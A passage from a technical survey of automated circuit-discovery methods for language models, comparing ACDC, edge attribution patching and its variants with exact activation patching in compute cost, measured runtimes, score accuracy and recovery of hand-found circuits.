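$$D(H_{\text{final}}) = \sum_{\text{removed } e} \Delta D_e < \tau \times (\text{number of removed edges})$$

This bound is too loose to be useful. On the Docstring task, whose graph has 1,377 edges, a threshold of 0.095 left 34 edges. The bound on the divergence was then about 128, but the measured divergence was 1.2. A threshold of 0.005 left 258 edges, with a divergence of 0.33. Researchers can't tell in advance which threshold will produce a circuit of a given size or quality, so they have to try several.

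ACDC needs a new search for each threshold. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study on speeding up ACDC, used 21 thresholds between 0.001 and 3.16 for each accuracy curve. EAP's ranking, by contrast, gives circuits of every size from a single set of scores.

### Counting the passes

The table gives the number of passes for one batch of prompt pairs. The counts for the exact methods exclude the two initial runs, one corrupted and one clean. Exact patching of every node covers the embedding, the heads and the MLP blocks, but not the logits, which have no output to patch.

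| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.1 8B | Grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of every node | 157 forward | 1,057 forward | nodes |
| Exact patching of every edge | 32,491 forward | 1,592,881 forward | edges |
| ACDC, one threshold | up to 32,491 forward | up to 1,592,881 forward | edges |
| NAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward | constant |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 2 forward, 1 backward | constant |
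| EAP-IG, mixed inputs, 5 steps | 6 forward, 5 backward | 6 forward, 5 backward | steps |
| EAP-IG, mixed activations, 5 steps | about 60 of each | about 160 of each | steps × layers |

The last two rows show the variants with integrated gradients. Hanna and colleagues take gradients at several mixtures of the clean and corrupted input embeddings. With five steps, this takes five forward and five backward passes plus the corrupted run. The clean prompt needs no separate run because it is the last mixture. The other variant mixes the outputs of components inside the model and repeats the procedure for each layer. Mueller and colleagues give its compute as proportional to $Z \cdot L$, for $Z$ steps and $L$ layers. The node-level versions take the same number of passes.

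A backward pass takes at most about as much compute as two forward passes, so EAP and NAP each take about as much as four. For GPT-2 Small, gradient-based node scores therefore take about 40 times less compute than exact patching, and edge scores take about 8,000 times less. For Llama 3.1 8B, the factors are about 260 and 400,000. Exact patching of whole components is practical in a small model, so a researcher who needs only 157 node effects has little reason to accept an approximation. At the edge level, the experiment is often possible only with the approximation.

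Nanda points out that exact patching is practical for coarse patches but soon becomes impractical for single neurons or pairs of heads. If the nodes are single coordinates of each component's output, GPT-2 Small has $157 \times 768 = 120{,}576$ of them, almost four times the number of edges between whole components, but NAP still takes three passes.

Methods that use the same number of passes can still do different amounts of work. EAP also multiplies every source's difference by every receiver's gradient. For GPT-2 Small, this takes about 54 million multiplications per token, a little under half of what a forward pass takes. For Llama 3.1 8B, it takes about 13 billion, compared with roughly 8 billion for a forward pass. Skipping the pairs in which the receiver comes before the source roughly halves the extra multiplications for both models. The extra work is noticeable in large models, but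 it is still far less than the work of 1.6 million passes.

### Why the growth is quadratic

ACDC tests each edge at most once, so the number of forward passes grows in proportion to the number of edges, and therefore quadratically with the number of nodes. A model with $n$ heads has roughly $1.5n^2$ edges, because each head has three inputs and can read, on average, about half of the other heads. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues describe this growth correctly in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, but Syed and colleagues mistakenly write that the number of passes grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

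An exhaustive search for the best circuit would have to consider every subset of the edges, which means $2^{32{,}491}$ subgraphs for GPT-2 Small. ACDC searches greedily to avoid this exponential growth. Path patching can give the same component different inputs along different routes, so it needs a separate copy of everything upstream for each route. According to *How To Do Patching Fast*, the compute this takes is in general exponential in the number of layers.

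In their course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) call ACDC intractable for larger models because each edge needs its own forward pass. The number of edges grows quadratically with the number of nodes, and each pass also takes more computation in a larger model. Llama 3.1 8B has 49 times as many edges as GPT-2 Small and about 70 times as many parameters, so a full search would take over 3,000 times as much computation.

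### Patching any set of edges in one pass

Late in a search, a single ACDC test has to hold thousands of removed edges at their corrupted values. The official ACDC code does this with hooks, small functions that intercept the model's activations, and slows down as the circuit keeps more edges. *How To Do Patching Fast* describes a quicker implementation, released as the AutoCircuit library.

AutoCircuit stores the corrupted outputs $z'_u$ of all sources in one array and fills a second array with the current outputs $z_u$ during the forward pass. Each receiver $v$ has a mask value $\mu_{uv}$ for each source $u$, where 0 leaves the edge alone and 1 corrupts it. When the pass reaches $v$, AutoCircuit adds $\sum_{u \text{ before } v} \mu_{uv}\,(z'_u - z_u)$ to $v$'s input. This sum is a single matrix operation, which is fast on a GPU and takes the same time for one patched edge as for thousands.

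The same code can compute EAP scores. With all masks at 0, the derivative of the metric with respect to $\mu_{uv}$ is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial \mu_{uv}} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v} = s_{uv}$$

so one backward pass to the masks yields the score of every edge. A researcher can therefore get exact effects and gradient scores from one implementation, which rules out differences in how two libraries define the graph.

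The post compares AutoCircuit with the official code by running ACDC at a range of thresholds on a two-layer model with 0.5 million parameters. AutoCircuit was much faster, and its running time did not depend on how many edges the circuit kept. The comparison overstates the benefit of the masks alone, because AutoCircuit also reuses the results of earlier layers. The author expects a similar ratio for larger models but did not measure it, because ACDC was too slow on GPT-2 at thresholds that keep more than half the edges.

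Reusing earlier layers is a considerable saving in its own right. ACDC works backwards from the logits, so everything before the receiver is still intact when it tests an edge, and only the receiver's layer and the layers after it have to run again. In GPT-2 Small, $49 + 481l$ edges end in layer $l$, and testing one of them takes $12 - l$ of the 12 layers. The total is

$$\frac{1}{12}\sum_{l=0}^{11} (49 + 481l)(12 - l) \approx 11{,}800$$

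full passes rather than 32,491, leaving aside the final step that computes the logits. Most edges end in late layers, where a test is cheap.

ACDC's tests are harder to run in parallel than those in one-at-a-time patching, because the outcome of each test determines how the next is set up. Patching tests don't depend on one another, so a researcher can spread them over many GPUs.

### Memory

Edge patching needs the separate terms of the residual stream, so the software has to store the output of every source at every token. In 32-bit precision, this takes $157 \times 768 \times 4$ bytes, or about 0.5 MB, per token for GPT-2 Small and about 17 MB per token for Llama 3.1 8B. A set of 200 prompts with 15 tokens each then needs about 1.4 GB for the small model and 52 GB for the large one. AutoCircuit's second array doubles these figures if all the prompts run in one batch.

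EAP can process the prompts in small batches and add up the scores, so it only has to store one batch at a time. ACDC can also split its prompts into batches, but it must average over all of them before keeping or removing an edge. It therefore has to store the corrupted outputs for the whole set throughout the search, or recompute them for each test.

EAP needs extra memory for the backward pass, which uses intermediate results from every layer, whereas ACDC needs no gradients. The 1.6 million EAP scores take up only about 6 MB.

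### Measured runtimes

Bhaskar and colleagues timed ACDC, EAP and their own method, Edge Pruning, on the indirect object task with GPT-2 Small, using one Nvidia H100 GPU. Edge Pruning learns a mask over the edges by gradient descent. All three methods produced circuits with about 3.4% of the model's edges.

| | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5 h 13 min | 11 h 19 min | not run |
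| EAP | 21 s | 43 s | 3 h 24 min |
| Edge Pruning | 46 min | 49 min | 51 min |

EAP was about 900 times faster than ACDC, well short of the factor of 8,000 expected from the pass counts. The difference is probably because ACDC skipped the edges of components it had already cut off and the EAP code used the GPU inefficiently. The running time of both methods grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples. At the rate measured for 200 examples, ACDC would need more than 100 days for 100,000.

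With 100,000 examples, Edge Pruning was four times faster than EAP. Wang, Yang and colleagues point out that Edge Pruning's running time hardly changes with dataset size because it always takes the same number of training steps. But at this size, both methods process nearly every example about once, with few passes per example, so the difference in speed probably comes from implementation details such as batch size rather than from EAP itself.

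The same measurements give a rough idea of how long exact node patching would take. ACDC took at least 0.6 seconds per test on 200 examples, so 157 node patches would probably take a few minutes. EAP took 21 seconds. In a model of this size, using gradients therefore saves minutes for whole components and hours for edges.

Other reported running times for ACDC vary widely because they depend on the graph, the threshold and the number of prompts. Conmy and colleagues ran one search of GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task in 8 minutes, using 50 prompts and an Nvidia A100. They set a fairly high threshold and merged each head's query, key and value into one input, which leaves about 11,600 edges in the graph. Searches that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours.

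The amount of computation required has limited the available evidence. Syed and colleagues ran exact edge patching only on the small Docstring model because GPT-2 Small required too much computation. Mueller and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 Small and Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), but with fewer examples than for other methods. They have no exact edge scores for their models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. If ACDC's running time grew in proportion to the computation, a search on Llama 3.1 8B with 200 examples would take about two years on one H100.

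### Running ACDC at lower precision

Wang, Yang and colleagues reduce the time and memory each pass takes instead of the number of passes. Models usually store their weights and activations as 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, and 8-bit numbers take less memory and less time to process. But rounding everything to 8 bits ruins ACDC's search, because edges with small effects then appear to have none. The 8-bit format loses small differences when they are added to larger numbers. Between 8 and 16, for example, it can represent only whole numbers, so adding 0.3 to 9 gives 9.

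Per attention head quantisation (PAHQ) uses the fact that ACDC tests one edge at a time. It keeps the head at the start of the edge being tested in 32-bit precision, runs the other heads in 8-bit and uses 16-bit for everything else. The 32-bit weights stay in main memory until a test needs them, and PAHQ copies them to the GPU during the 8-bit computation.

The time and peak memory measurements are for the indirect object task with a threshold of 0.001, run on an Nvidia H20 GPU. The two smaller models have only attention layers.

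| | GPT-2 Small | Four-layer model | Two-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 99 min 18 s, 6.23 GB | 4 min 3 s, 3.30 GB | 28 s, 1.54 GB |
| ACDC, all 8-bit | 27 min 47 s, 4.15 GB | 1 min 17 s, 1.96 GB | 9 s, 0.99 GB |
| ACDC with PAHQ | 20 min 36 s, 4.24 GB | 1 min 1 s, 2.11 GB | 6 s, 1.21 GB |

On GPT-2 Small, PAHQ cut the search time by 79% and memory use by 32%. Most of the speedup came from scheduling copying and computing to overlap. Without this overlap, the search took 94 minutes, hardly less than ordinary ACDC.

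PAHQ found slightly worse circuits than ordinary ACDC. On the indirect object task, with a threshold of 0.01, ordinary ACDC's circuits preserved 92% of the model's behaviour when everything outside them was corrupted, compared with 85% for PAHQ's and 27% for those from all-8-bit ACDC.

PAHQ uses far less memory than Edge Pruning, which has to store separate component outputs and train its mask. Wang, Yang and colleagues measured 5 GB and 22 minutes for PAHQ on the H20, against 33 GB and about three and a half hours for Edge Pruning. Bhaskar and colleagues needed less than an hour for Edge Pruning on their H100, so runtimes from different machines are not comparable. They used 32 H100s for CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges.

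Wang, Yang and colleagues also ran PAHQ on larger versions of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL, where ordinary ACDC was too slow for comparison. They acknowledge that PAHQ does not solve the problem of scale, because the search still tests edges one by one. It also wouldn't help EAP much, because EAP scores all edges in the same backward pass, so every component would have to stay in high precision at once.

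## Comparing the scores with exact patching

Gradient scores estimate the effects that exact patching measures, so a researcher can test them by computing both for the same edges. Syed and colleagues did this for every edge of the four-layer Docstring model and found poor agreement. A line fitted to the results had an $R^2$ of 0.27, meaning the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects. Its slope was 0.531, so exact effects were typically about half as large as the estimates.

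The slope of 0.531 and the $R^2$ of 0.27 together point to scatter rather than a uniform exaggeration, although Syed and colleagues concluded that attribution patching makes edges look twice as important as they are. The slope of a least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation is $\sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$, so the ratio is $0.531/0.52 \approx 1.02$. Estimated and exact effects therefore vary by about the same amount overall, and halving every estimate would change neither the ranking nor the $R^2$.

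Some of the scatter comes from a few extreme overestimates. Syed and colleagues examined these by gradually moving an edge's activation from its clean to its corrupted value and recording the metric along the way. In the worst case, corrupting the edge raised the metric slightly. The curve was steepest at the clean end and bent downwards from there, so a straight line drawn from the clean end with the slope at that point overshot the true value.

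The other outliers they examined had curves of the same shape, and all of these edges start at the token or position embeddings. Syed and colleagues suggest that the curve bends because a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model. The size of the change may also matter. In the first layer, the embedding is the receiving head's entire input, so patching that edge replaces all of it.

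### What a poor fit means for the ranking

EAP uses the scores only to rank edges, so an error matters only if it changes which edges are selected. Suppose five edges have exact effects of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0, and the method estimates the last four correctly but gives the first a score of 6. The ranking is still correct, even though the $R^2$ between the scores and the exact effects is only 0.35.

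The ranking becomes less accurate when the errors differ between edges of similar strength. An overestimated edge can displace a stronger one, but it takes up only one place in a circuit of several hundred edges. A strong edge with an estimate near zero is a worse error, because no reasonable cut-off would include it. Kramár and colleagues make the same distinction for nodes. Exact patching of the top candidates exposes any overestimates among them, but finding the underestimates would require patching all the other candidates too.

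Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG scores with the exact effects of patching edges in GPT-2 Small on six tasks. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several inputs. Its scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. However, EAP's ranking of all the edges generally agreed better with the exact ranking, as measured by Kendall's correlation.

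A few edges with very large effects dominate Pearson's correlation. Kendall's correlation measures how often two rankings put a pair of edges in the same order, and it weights every pair equally. GPT-2 Small has about 528 million pairs of edges, but only 1,225 of them consist of two edges from the strongest 50. Kendall's correlation therefore mostly reflects the order of edges that no circuit would include. EAP-IG's top edges overlapped more with those from exact patching than EAP's did, but only up to about the top 50. The two methods' errors were nearly the same size on average.

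### Flat regions and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues investigated why important nodes can get scores near zero. They used Pythia, a family of open models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Each node was a single MLP neuron, or the query, key, value or output of an attention head, at one token position. They found two causes, saturated attention and cancellation. Their modified method, AtP*, includes a fix for each.

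The first repair deals with the flat ends of the softmax, the function that produces the attention weights. It recomputes the weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. For a query, the estimate is

$$(A_{\text{patch}} - A)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial A}$$

where $A$ holds the clean attention weights at one position and $A_{\text{patch}}$ holds the weights that result from combining the corrupted query with the clean keys. A key needs a sum of such terms, because every later token compares its query with that key. Repairing all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

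On one factual prompt, with "Barcelona" as the clean city and "Beijing" as the corrupted one, many of the nodes that plain attribution patching missed in Pythia-12B were queries and keys that changed the attention weights considerably when patched. The softmax repair accounted for most of the improvement for attention nodes.

GradDrop corrects for cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. To check that cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues took the three neurons that GradDrop helped most and divided each neuron's direct effect on the output by its total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with a direct effect. A ratio of 12.2 means indirect effects offset all but about a twelfth of the direct effect. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect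 routes.

Such failures were rare. Plain attribution patching found most of the important nodes with little compute, and it did only somewhat worse when the clean and corrupted prompts were unrelated passages of text.

### Measuring the curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the error itself instead of repairing one nonlinear step at a time. If a patch changes an activation by $\delta$, the error of the linear estimate is

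$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric at the clean value, and the remainder $\Phi$ grows with the cube of the distance. $H$ reflects every nonlinear step between the patched activation and the output.

Zhang and Wang argue that most of this curvature comes from the downstream network rather than the patched component. They patched the inputs of MLP neurons in three model families and compared the metric's curvature with that of the neuron's activation function. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. When they corrected the estimates using only the activation function's curvature, the error exceeded 750%, larger than with no correction.

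This evidence is weaker than it looks. Let $z$ be the neuron's input, $f$ its activation function and $a = f(z)$ its output. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2m}{dz^2} = \frac{dm}{da}\, f''(z) + \frac{d^2m}{da^2}\, f'(z)^2$$

The first term is the activation function's contribution. It includes the slope $dm/da$, which differs between neurons, but Zhang and Wang compare the total with $f''(z)$ alone. The correlation could therefore be close to zero even if the first term dominated.

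Their other measurements suggest that most of the error in estimates for neuron inputs comes from the neuron's own activation function. Exact patching gives the same effect for a neuron's input as for its output, but only the input estimate has to approximate the activation function. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% for inputs and 6.2% for outputs. For attention heads, Zhang and Wang patch the output, so all the curvature is downstream of the patch. The same holds for edges, where even the receiver's softmax or activation function comes after the patch.

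The curvature also provides a warning sign. If $\hat\Delta$ is the ordinary estimate, the reliability score is

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

A score of 0.1 means the missing second-order term is a tenth of the estimate. A score near 1 means the term could cancel the estimate or double it. On 3,600 measurements from heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all estimates, and only 36% of those were that far off.

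The correction adds the second-order term to the estimate:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

$H$ is far too large to compute in full, but the correction needs only the product $H\delta$. One backward pass gives the gradient $g$, and a second backward pass from the scalar $g^\top\delta$ gives $H\delta$. The reliability score uses the same product, so computing the score also gives the correction.

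A single correction can overshoot when the patch is large. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the patch into $K$ equal steps and apply the second-order formula at each one:

$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\nabla m(a_{k-1})^\top \frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_{k-1})\,\delta\right], \qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\,\delta$$

The bound on the remaining error falls with the square of $K$. The table shows results for attention heads. The error is averaged over the five heads with the largest exact effects and given as a percentage of the range of exact effects. In the factual tasks, the model completes a statement of fact, and the corrupted prompt has a random token in one position.

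| Model and task | No correction | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Greater-Than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

Five steps reduced the error for Llama 3.1 8B by 82% on IOI but by only 8% on the factual task. For Pythia-410M on IOI, a single step more than doubled the error, because the patch was too large for a second-order formula.

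Head 4.11 in GPT-2 Small has the seventh-largest exact effect on IOI, 0.77, but attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.17 and ranked the head 27th. One correction step raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

Some of the remaining error probably comes from a difference between the estimates and the exact measurements other than curvature. Zhang and Wang also integrated the gradient for one head at a time, moving that head's activation from its clean to its corrupted value while holding all other activations clean. By their account this integral equals the head's exact patching effect, so the error should shrink towards zero as the number of steps increases. But on IOI in Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35.

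Zhang and Wang also report that their correction has a lower median error than AtP* on attention heads in Pythia-410M (1.0% against 2.9%). But they had to reimplement AtP*, and their version may differ from the original. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas Kramár and colleagues block whole layers in turn. The comparison may therefore not apply to the original method.

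In a follow-up with Minxing Zheng, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), Zhang and Wang learn the typical errors from a sample of exact patches and use them to correct the other estimates. Within a prompt, they patch 256 neurons per layer exactly, in models of up to 32 billion parameters. They also correct estimates for attention heads across prompts. Like the second-order correction, this method applies to nodes.

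### Averaging the gradient

EAP-IG replaces the gradient at the clean prompt with an average over mixtures of the two prompts. If $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted input embeddings, its score is

$$s_{uv} = \delta_u^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} g_v\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

where $g_v(\cdot)$ is the gradient at receiver $v$ when the model runs on the mixed input, and $m$ is the number of steps. Hanna and colleagues use five, although the original work on integrated gradients recommends 20 to 300. They suggest that clean and corrupted prompts are already close together, or that an accurate integral matters little for finding circuits.

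EAP-IG mixes the clean and corrupted inputs, which changes every component at once, so it does not estimate the effect of patching one edge in an otherwise clean model. For example, suppose the two edges in the theory section's logical examples carry signals $a$ and $b$, which both fall steadily from 1 to 0 as the input changes from clean to corrupted. The gradient for $a$ is $b$ in the AND case, $m = ab$, and $1 - b$ in the OR case, $m = a + b - ab$. Both gradients average ½ along the path.

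| | Exact effect of one edge | EAP score | EAP-IG score | Exact effect of both edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | −1 | −½ | −1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | −½ | −1 |

These values are for many steps; with five steps, EAP-IG gives −0.6 for AND and −0.4 for OR. EAP matches the single-edge effects exactly, while EAP-IG gets both wrong. But EAP-IG's scores for the two edges add up to their joint effect, and it detects the redundant edges that EAP and single-edge patching miss. This may help explain why Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG often gives better circuits without being consistently closer to exact patching.

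A simpler version of EAP-IG averages only the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts, which takes two backward passes. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG produced better circuits than this version on only one of the six tasks.

A third version mixes activations instead of inputs. The prompt stays clean, and the researcher moves the source's output from its corrupted to its clean value:

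$$s_{uv} = \delta_u^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} g_v \Big|_{\,z_u \leftarrow\, z'_u + \frac{k}{m}(z_u - z'_u)}$$

If only one source moves, the scores of its outgoing edges add up to its exact node effect, given enough steps. The individual scores may differ from the exact edge effects, because the changed output reaches all the receivers, not only $v$. Getting the exact effect of one edge would require moving only the copy that $v$ reads, which takes $m$ passes for each edge.

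This version has to handle the layers one at a time. If the researcher overwrote the outputs of an early and a late component in the same run, changes in the early component could not pass through the late one, and the early component's gradient would be wrong. Only heads in the same layer can share a run. Hanna and colleagues found that this version and EAP-IG over inputs produced circuits of about the same quality.

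### Choosing a different path

Averaging wastes computation if many of the sampled points lie in flat regions. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined an edge on the IOI task and found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the straight path between the two inputs. They call such stretches saturation regions.

Their method, EAP-GP, chooses a path that depends on the model. It starts at the clean input $\gamma_0$, and each step moves in the direction that most rapidly brings the model's output $G$ closer to its output on the corrupted input $x'$:

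$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{d_j}{\lVert d_j \rVert}, \qquad d_j = \nabla_{\gamma_j} \lVert G(\gamma_j) - G(x') \rVert^2$$

The score of an edge is again $\delta_u$ times the average gradient at the receiver, now taken at five points on this path.

A correct integral assigns zero to any stretch of the path where the metric does not change, so flat stretches are not errors in themselves. Skipping them concentrates the samples where the gradient is large, but the formula still multiplies the average gradient by the whole difference $\delta_u$. A path integral would instead multiply each gradient by the step taken at that point. The steps also all have length 1, so the formula does not guarantee that the path ends at the corrupted input.

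Zhang and colleagues tested EAP-GP on edges in three sizes of GPT-2. They judged it by the quality of the circuits rather than the accuracy of individual scores. Circuit quality improved most clearly on IOI. The method is slow because each step needs an additional forward and backward pass to find the next point. On IOI it took 233 seconds, compared with 50 for EAP-IG and 13 for EAP.

### Replacing nonlinear steps with linear ones

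Relevance patching (RelP; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the backward pass rather than the points at which gradients are computed. It keeps the ordinary forward pass but treats parts of each nonlinear step as constants during backpropagation, following rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining a network's predictions.

| Part of the model | Ordinary computation | What RelP does in the backward pass |
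|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Divides by a factor that depends on the input | Holds the factor fixed |
| Activation function | $x\,\Phi(x)$ | Holds $\Phi(x)$ fixed |
| Attention | Sums values, weighted by attention | Holds the attention weights fixed |
| Multiplicative gate | Multiplies two signals | Halves the gradient |

The score is $\delta_u^\top \rho$, where the coefficient $\rho$ from this modified backward pass replaces the gradient. RelP therefore needs no more passes than ordinary attribution patching.

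RelP's rule for activation functions replaces the tangent at the clean value with a line from the origin through the clean point. For example, SiLU is $x\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. If its input falls from 3 to 0, its output falls by 2.86. RelP predicts this exactly, while the gradient predicts a fall of 3.26. If the input rises from −3 to 3, the output rises by 3, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.53. RelP gets the sign right but predicts a rise of only 0.28, because the clean value lies in the flat part of the function.

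Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with exact patching at the node level, using 100 pairs of IOI prompts and eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. They patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the Pearson correlation with exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP improved the correlations less for attention outputs.

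These are large nodes, for which attribution patching is least accurate, so the improvement may be smaller for edges. A few bad estimates can also sharply lower a Pearson correlation. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching was especially inaccurate for the first MLP block, and a similar outlier could be much of the reason the correlation here is only 0.006.

The attention rule affects edges more seriously. A head's queries and keys affect its output only through the attention weights. Because the rule treats these weights as constants, the coefficient for every query and key is zero, and so is the score of every edge into them. In GPT-2 Small, 20,880 of the 32,491 edges therefore score zero, including those through which the S-Inhibition Heads influence the Name Movers' attention. The S-Inhibition Heads can still get nonzero node scores through other routes, but an edge ranking that uses this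 rule cannot recover those connections.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied RelP to single MLP neurons and the connections between them in Llama 3.1 8B. They compared RelP with integrated gradients over activations as ways to choose neurons for a grammar task. RelP needed one backward pass instead of ten and gave better circuits in almost all settings. They compared the quality of neuron circuits, so their results do not test the accuracy of edge scores.

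### Which repairs can score every edge at once

EAP is fast because all the edges into a receiver share one gradient. We can tell whether a repair keeps this advantage from its formula. The conclusions in this part are deduced from the formulas, not measured.

| Repair | Shared by all edges into a receiver? | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Exact softmax (AtP*) | No | Nodes, against exact patching |
| GradDrop (AtP*) | Yes, for each blocked layer | Nodes, against exact patching |
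| EAP-IG over inputs | Yes | Edges, against exact patching |
| EAP-IG over activations | Only by sources in the same layer | Edges, by circuit quality |
| EAP-GP | Yes | Edges, by circuit quality |
| RelP | Yes | Nodes, against exact patching |
| Second-order correction | Only if all components move together | Nodes, against exact patching |

EAP-IG over inputs averages the gradients into one vector per receiver, so it can multiply that vector by the differences of all the sources. EAP-GP can do the same because it needs only one path for each prompt pair. RelP also has one coefficient vector per receiver. GradDrop has one gradient per receiver for each blocked layer, so it needs a separate matrix of edge scores for each layer before averaging the scores' absolute values.

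The exact softmax repair loses the advantage because each source changes the receiver's query differently, so the researcher has to recompute the attention weights for every source. GPT-2 Small has 10,440 edges into queries but only 144 heads, so the repair computes about 72 times as many attention patterns as a forward pass. Edges into keys need a similar amount of computation. But each recomputation covers only one head, so it takes much less computation than patching the edge exactly.

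The second-order term for an edge is $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_u^\top H_v\,\delta_u$, where $H_v$ is the matrix of second derivatives at the receiver's input. All the sources share $H_v$, but backpropagation produces only the product $H_v\delta_u$, which has to be computed separately for each edge. GPT-2 Small would need 32,491 such products for each prompt pair. Each takes a backward pass, which uses more compute than the single forward pass of an exact patch. Exact patching would therefore take less compute and have no approximation error. The same applies to computing second-order corrections for heads one at a time.

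Zhang and Wang make the correction fast by computing one product for all components together. This moves every component at once, so the term for component $i$ becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

The joint correction sums interactions with all the other components, whereas the isolated correction contains only $H_{ii}$. In the AND and OR examples, the isolated correction is zero and leaves the exact values of −1 and 0 unchanged. The joint version gives −½ in both cases, the same as EAP-IG. The joint version is fast, but it does not estimate the effect of a single patch.

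They report 5.8 seconds for all edges of GPT-2 Small on 100 examples, against 1.6 seconds for EAP. The 5.8 seconds must be for a joint version, because separate corrections would have required more than 3 million products in that time. For circuit benchmarks, they used what they call exact isolated-edge scores, and these timings do not indicate how long those scores take to compute.

### Accurate scores can still give a poor circuit

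Exact patching measures the effect of one edge at a time, and these effects do not determine how a set of edges behaves together. Even a perfect estimate of the exact scores would have this limitation. Hanna and colleagues built circuits from both exact scores and estimates. On a task in which GPT-2 Small names the category of an object, such as "gems" for diamonds, EAP-IG with the KL divergence found a circuit of 2,000 edges that fully preserved the model's performance. Neither of the circuits based on exact scores did as well. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit may have done so partly by leaving out components that work against the right answer.

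A circuit can share most of its edges with the exact-patching circuit and still preserve the model's behaviour poorly. In a subject-verb agreement task, the model has to choose a verb form that fits a singular or plural subject. From about 250 edges upwards, EAP's circuit shared more edges with the exact-patching circuit than EAP-IG's did. At about 250 edges, however, EAP's circuit preserved the model's behaviour poorly, while the other two preserved it well. EAP's circuit probably failed because it left out the edge from the embedding to the first MLP block, which the model needs for this task but which counts as only one edge among 250 when measuring overlap.

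## Recovering circuits that are already known

Another way to test a search method is to check how much of a circuit that was already found by hand it recovers. This test uses the selected edges rather than individual scores, so it also works for ACDC.

### Marking against a reference

Let $R$ be the edges of the hand-found reference circuit, $E$ all the edges in the graph and $C$ the edges that a method selects. Two rates describe the result:

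$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{|C \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{|C \setminus R|}{|E \setminus R|}$$

A looser threshold selects more edges, which tends to raise both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the first rate against the second across all thresholds. For a method that ranks edges, the area under the curve is the probability that a random edge in the reference circuit ranks above a random edge outside it. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and a random ranking has an area of 0.5 on average.

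A large area under the ROC curve doesn't guarantee a circuit of mostly correct edges, because reference edges are rare. The IOI reference that Conmy and colleagues use has 1,041 of 32,923 edges. A method that finds 80% of them with a false positive rate of 5% does well on the curve, but its circuit contains 833 correct edges and 1,594 incorrect ones.

ACDC produces a separate circuit for each threshold instead of a ranking, so its ROC curve has only a limited number of points. Conmy and colleagues join these points with steps, which assumes the worst about the thresholds they didn't try. If a method has a single point, with true and false positive rates both at 0.5, a straight line through it gives an area of 0.5, but steps give 0.25. A method can therefore score below 0.5 without doing worse than chance.

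### ACDC against two pruning methods

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two methods adapted from pruning research. Subnetwork probing learns a mask over the nodes by gradient descent, with a penalty for each node it keeps. Head importance score for pruning (HISP) ranks nodes by the absolute NAP score, averaged over the prompts and normalised within each layer. The nodes in this comparison are MLP blocks and each head's separate queries, keys and values. Both pruning methods select nodes, so their circuits include every edge between two selected nodes.

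The table shows the areas with the KL divergence as the metric and corrupted prompts as the source of replacement values.

| | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
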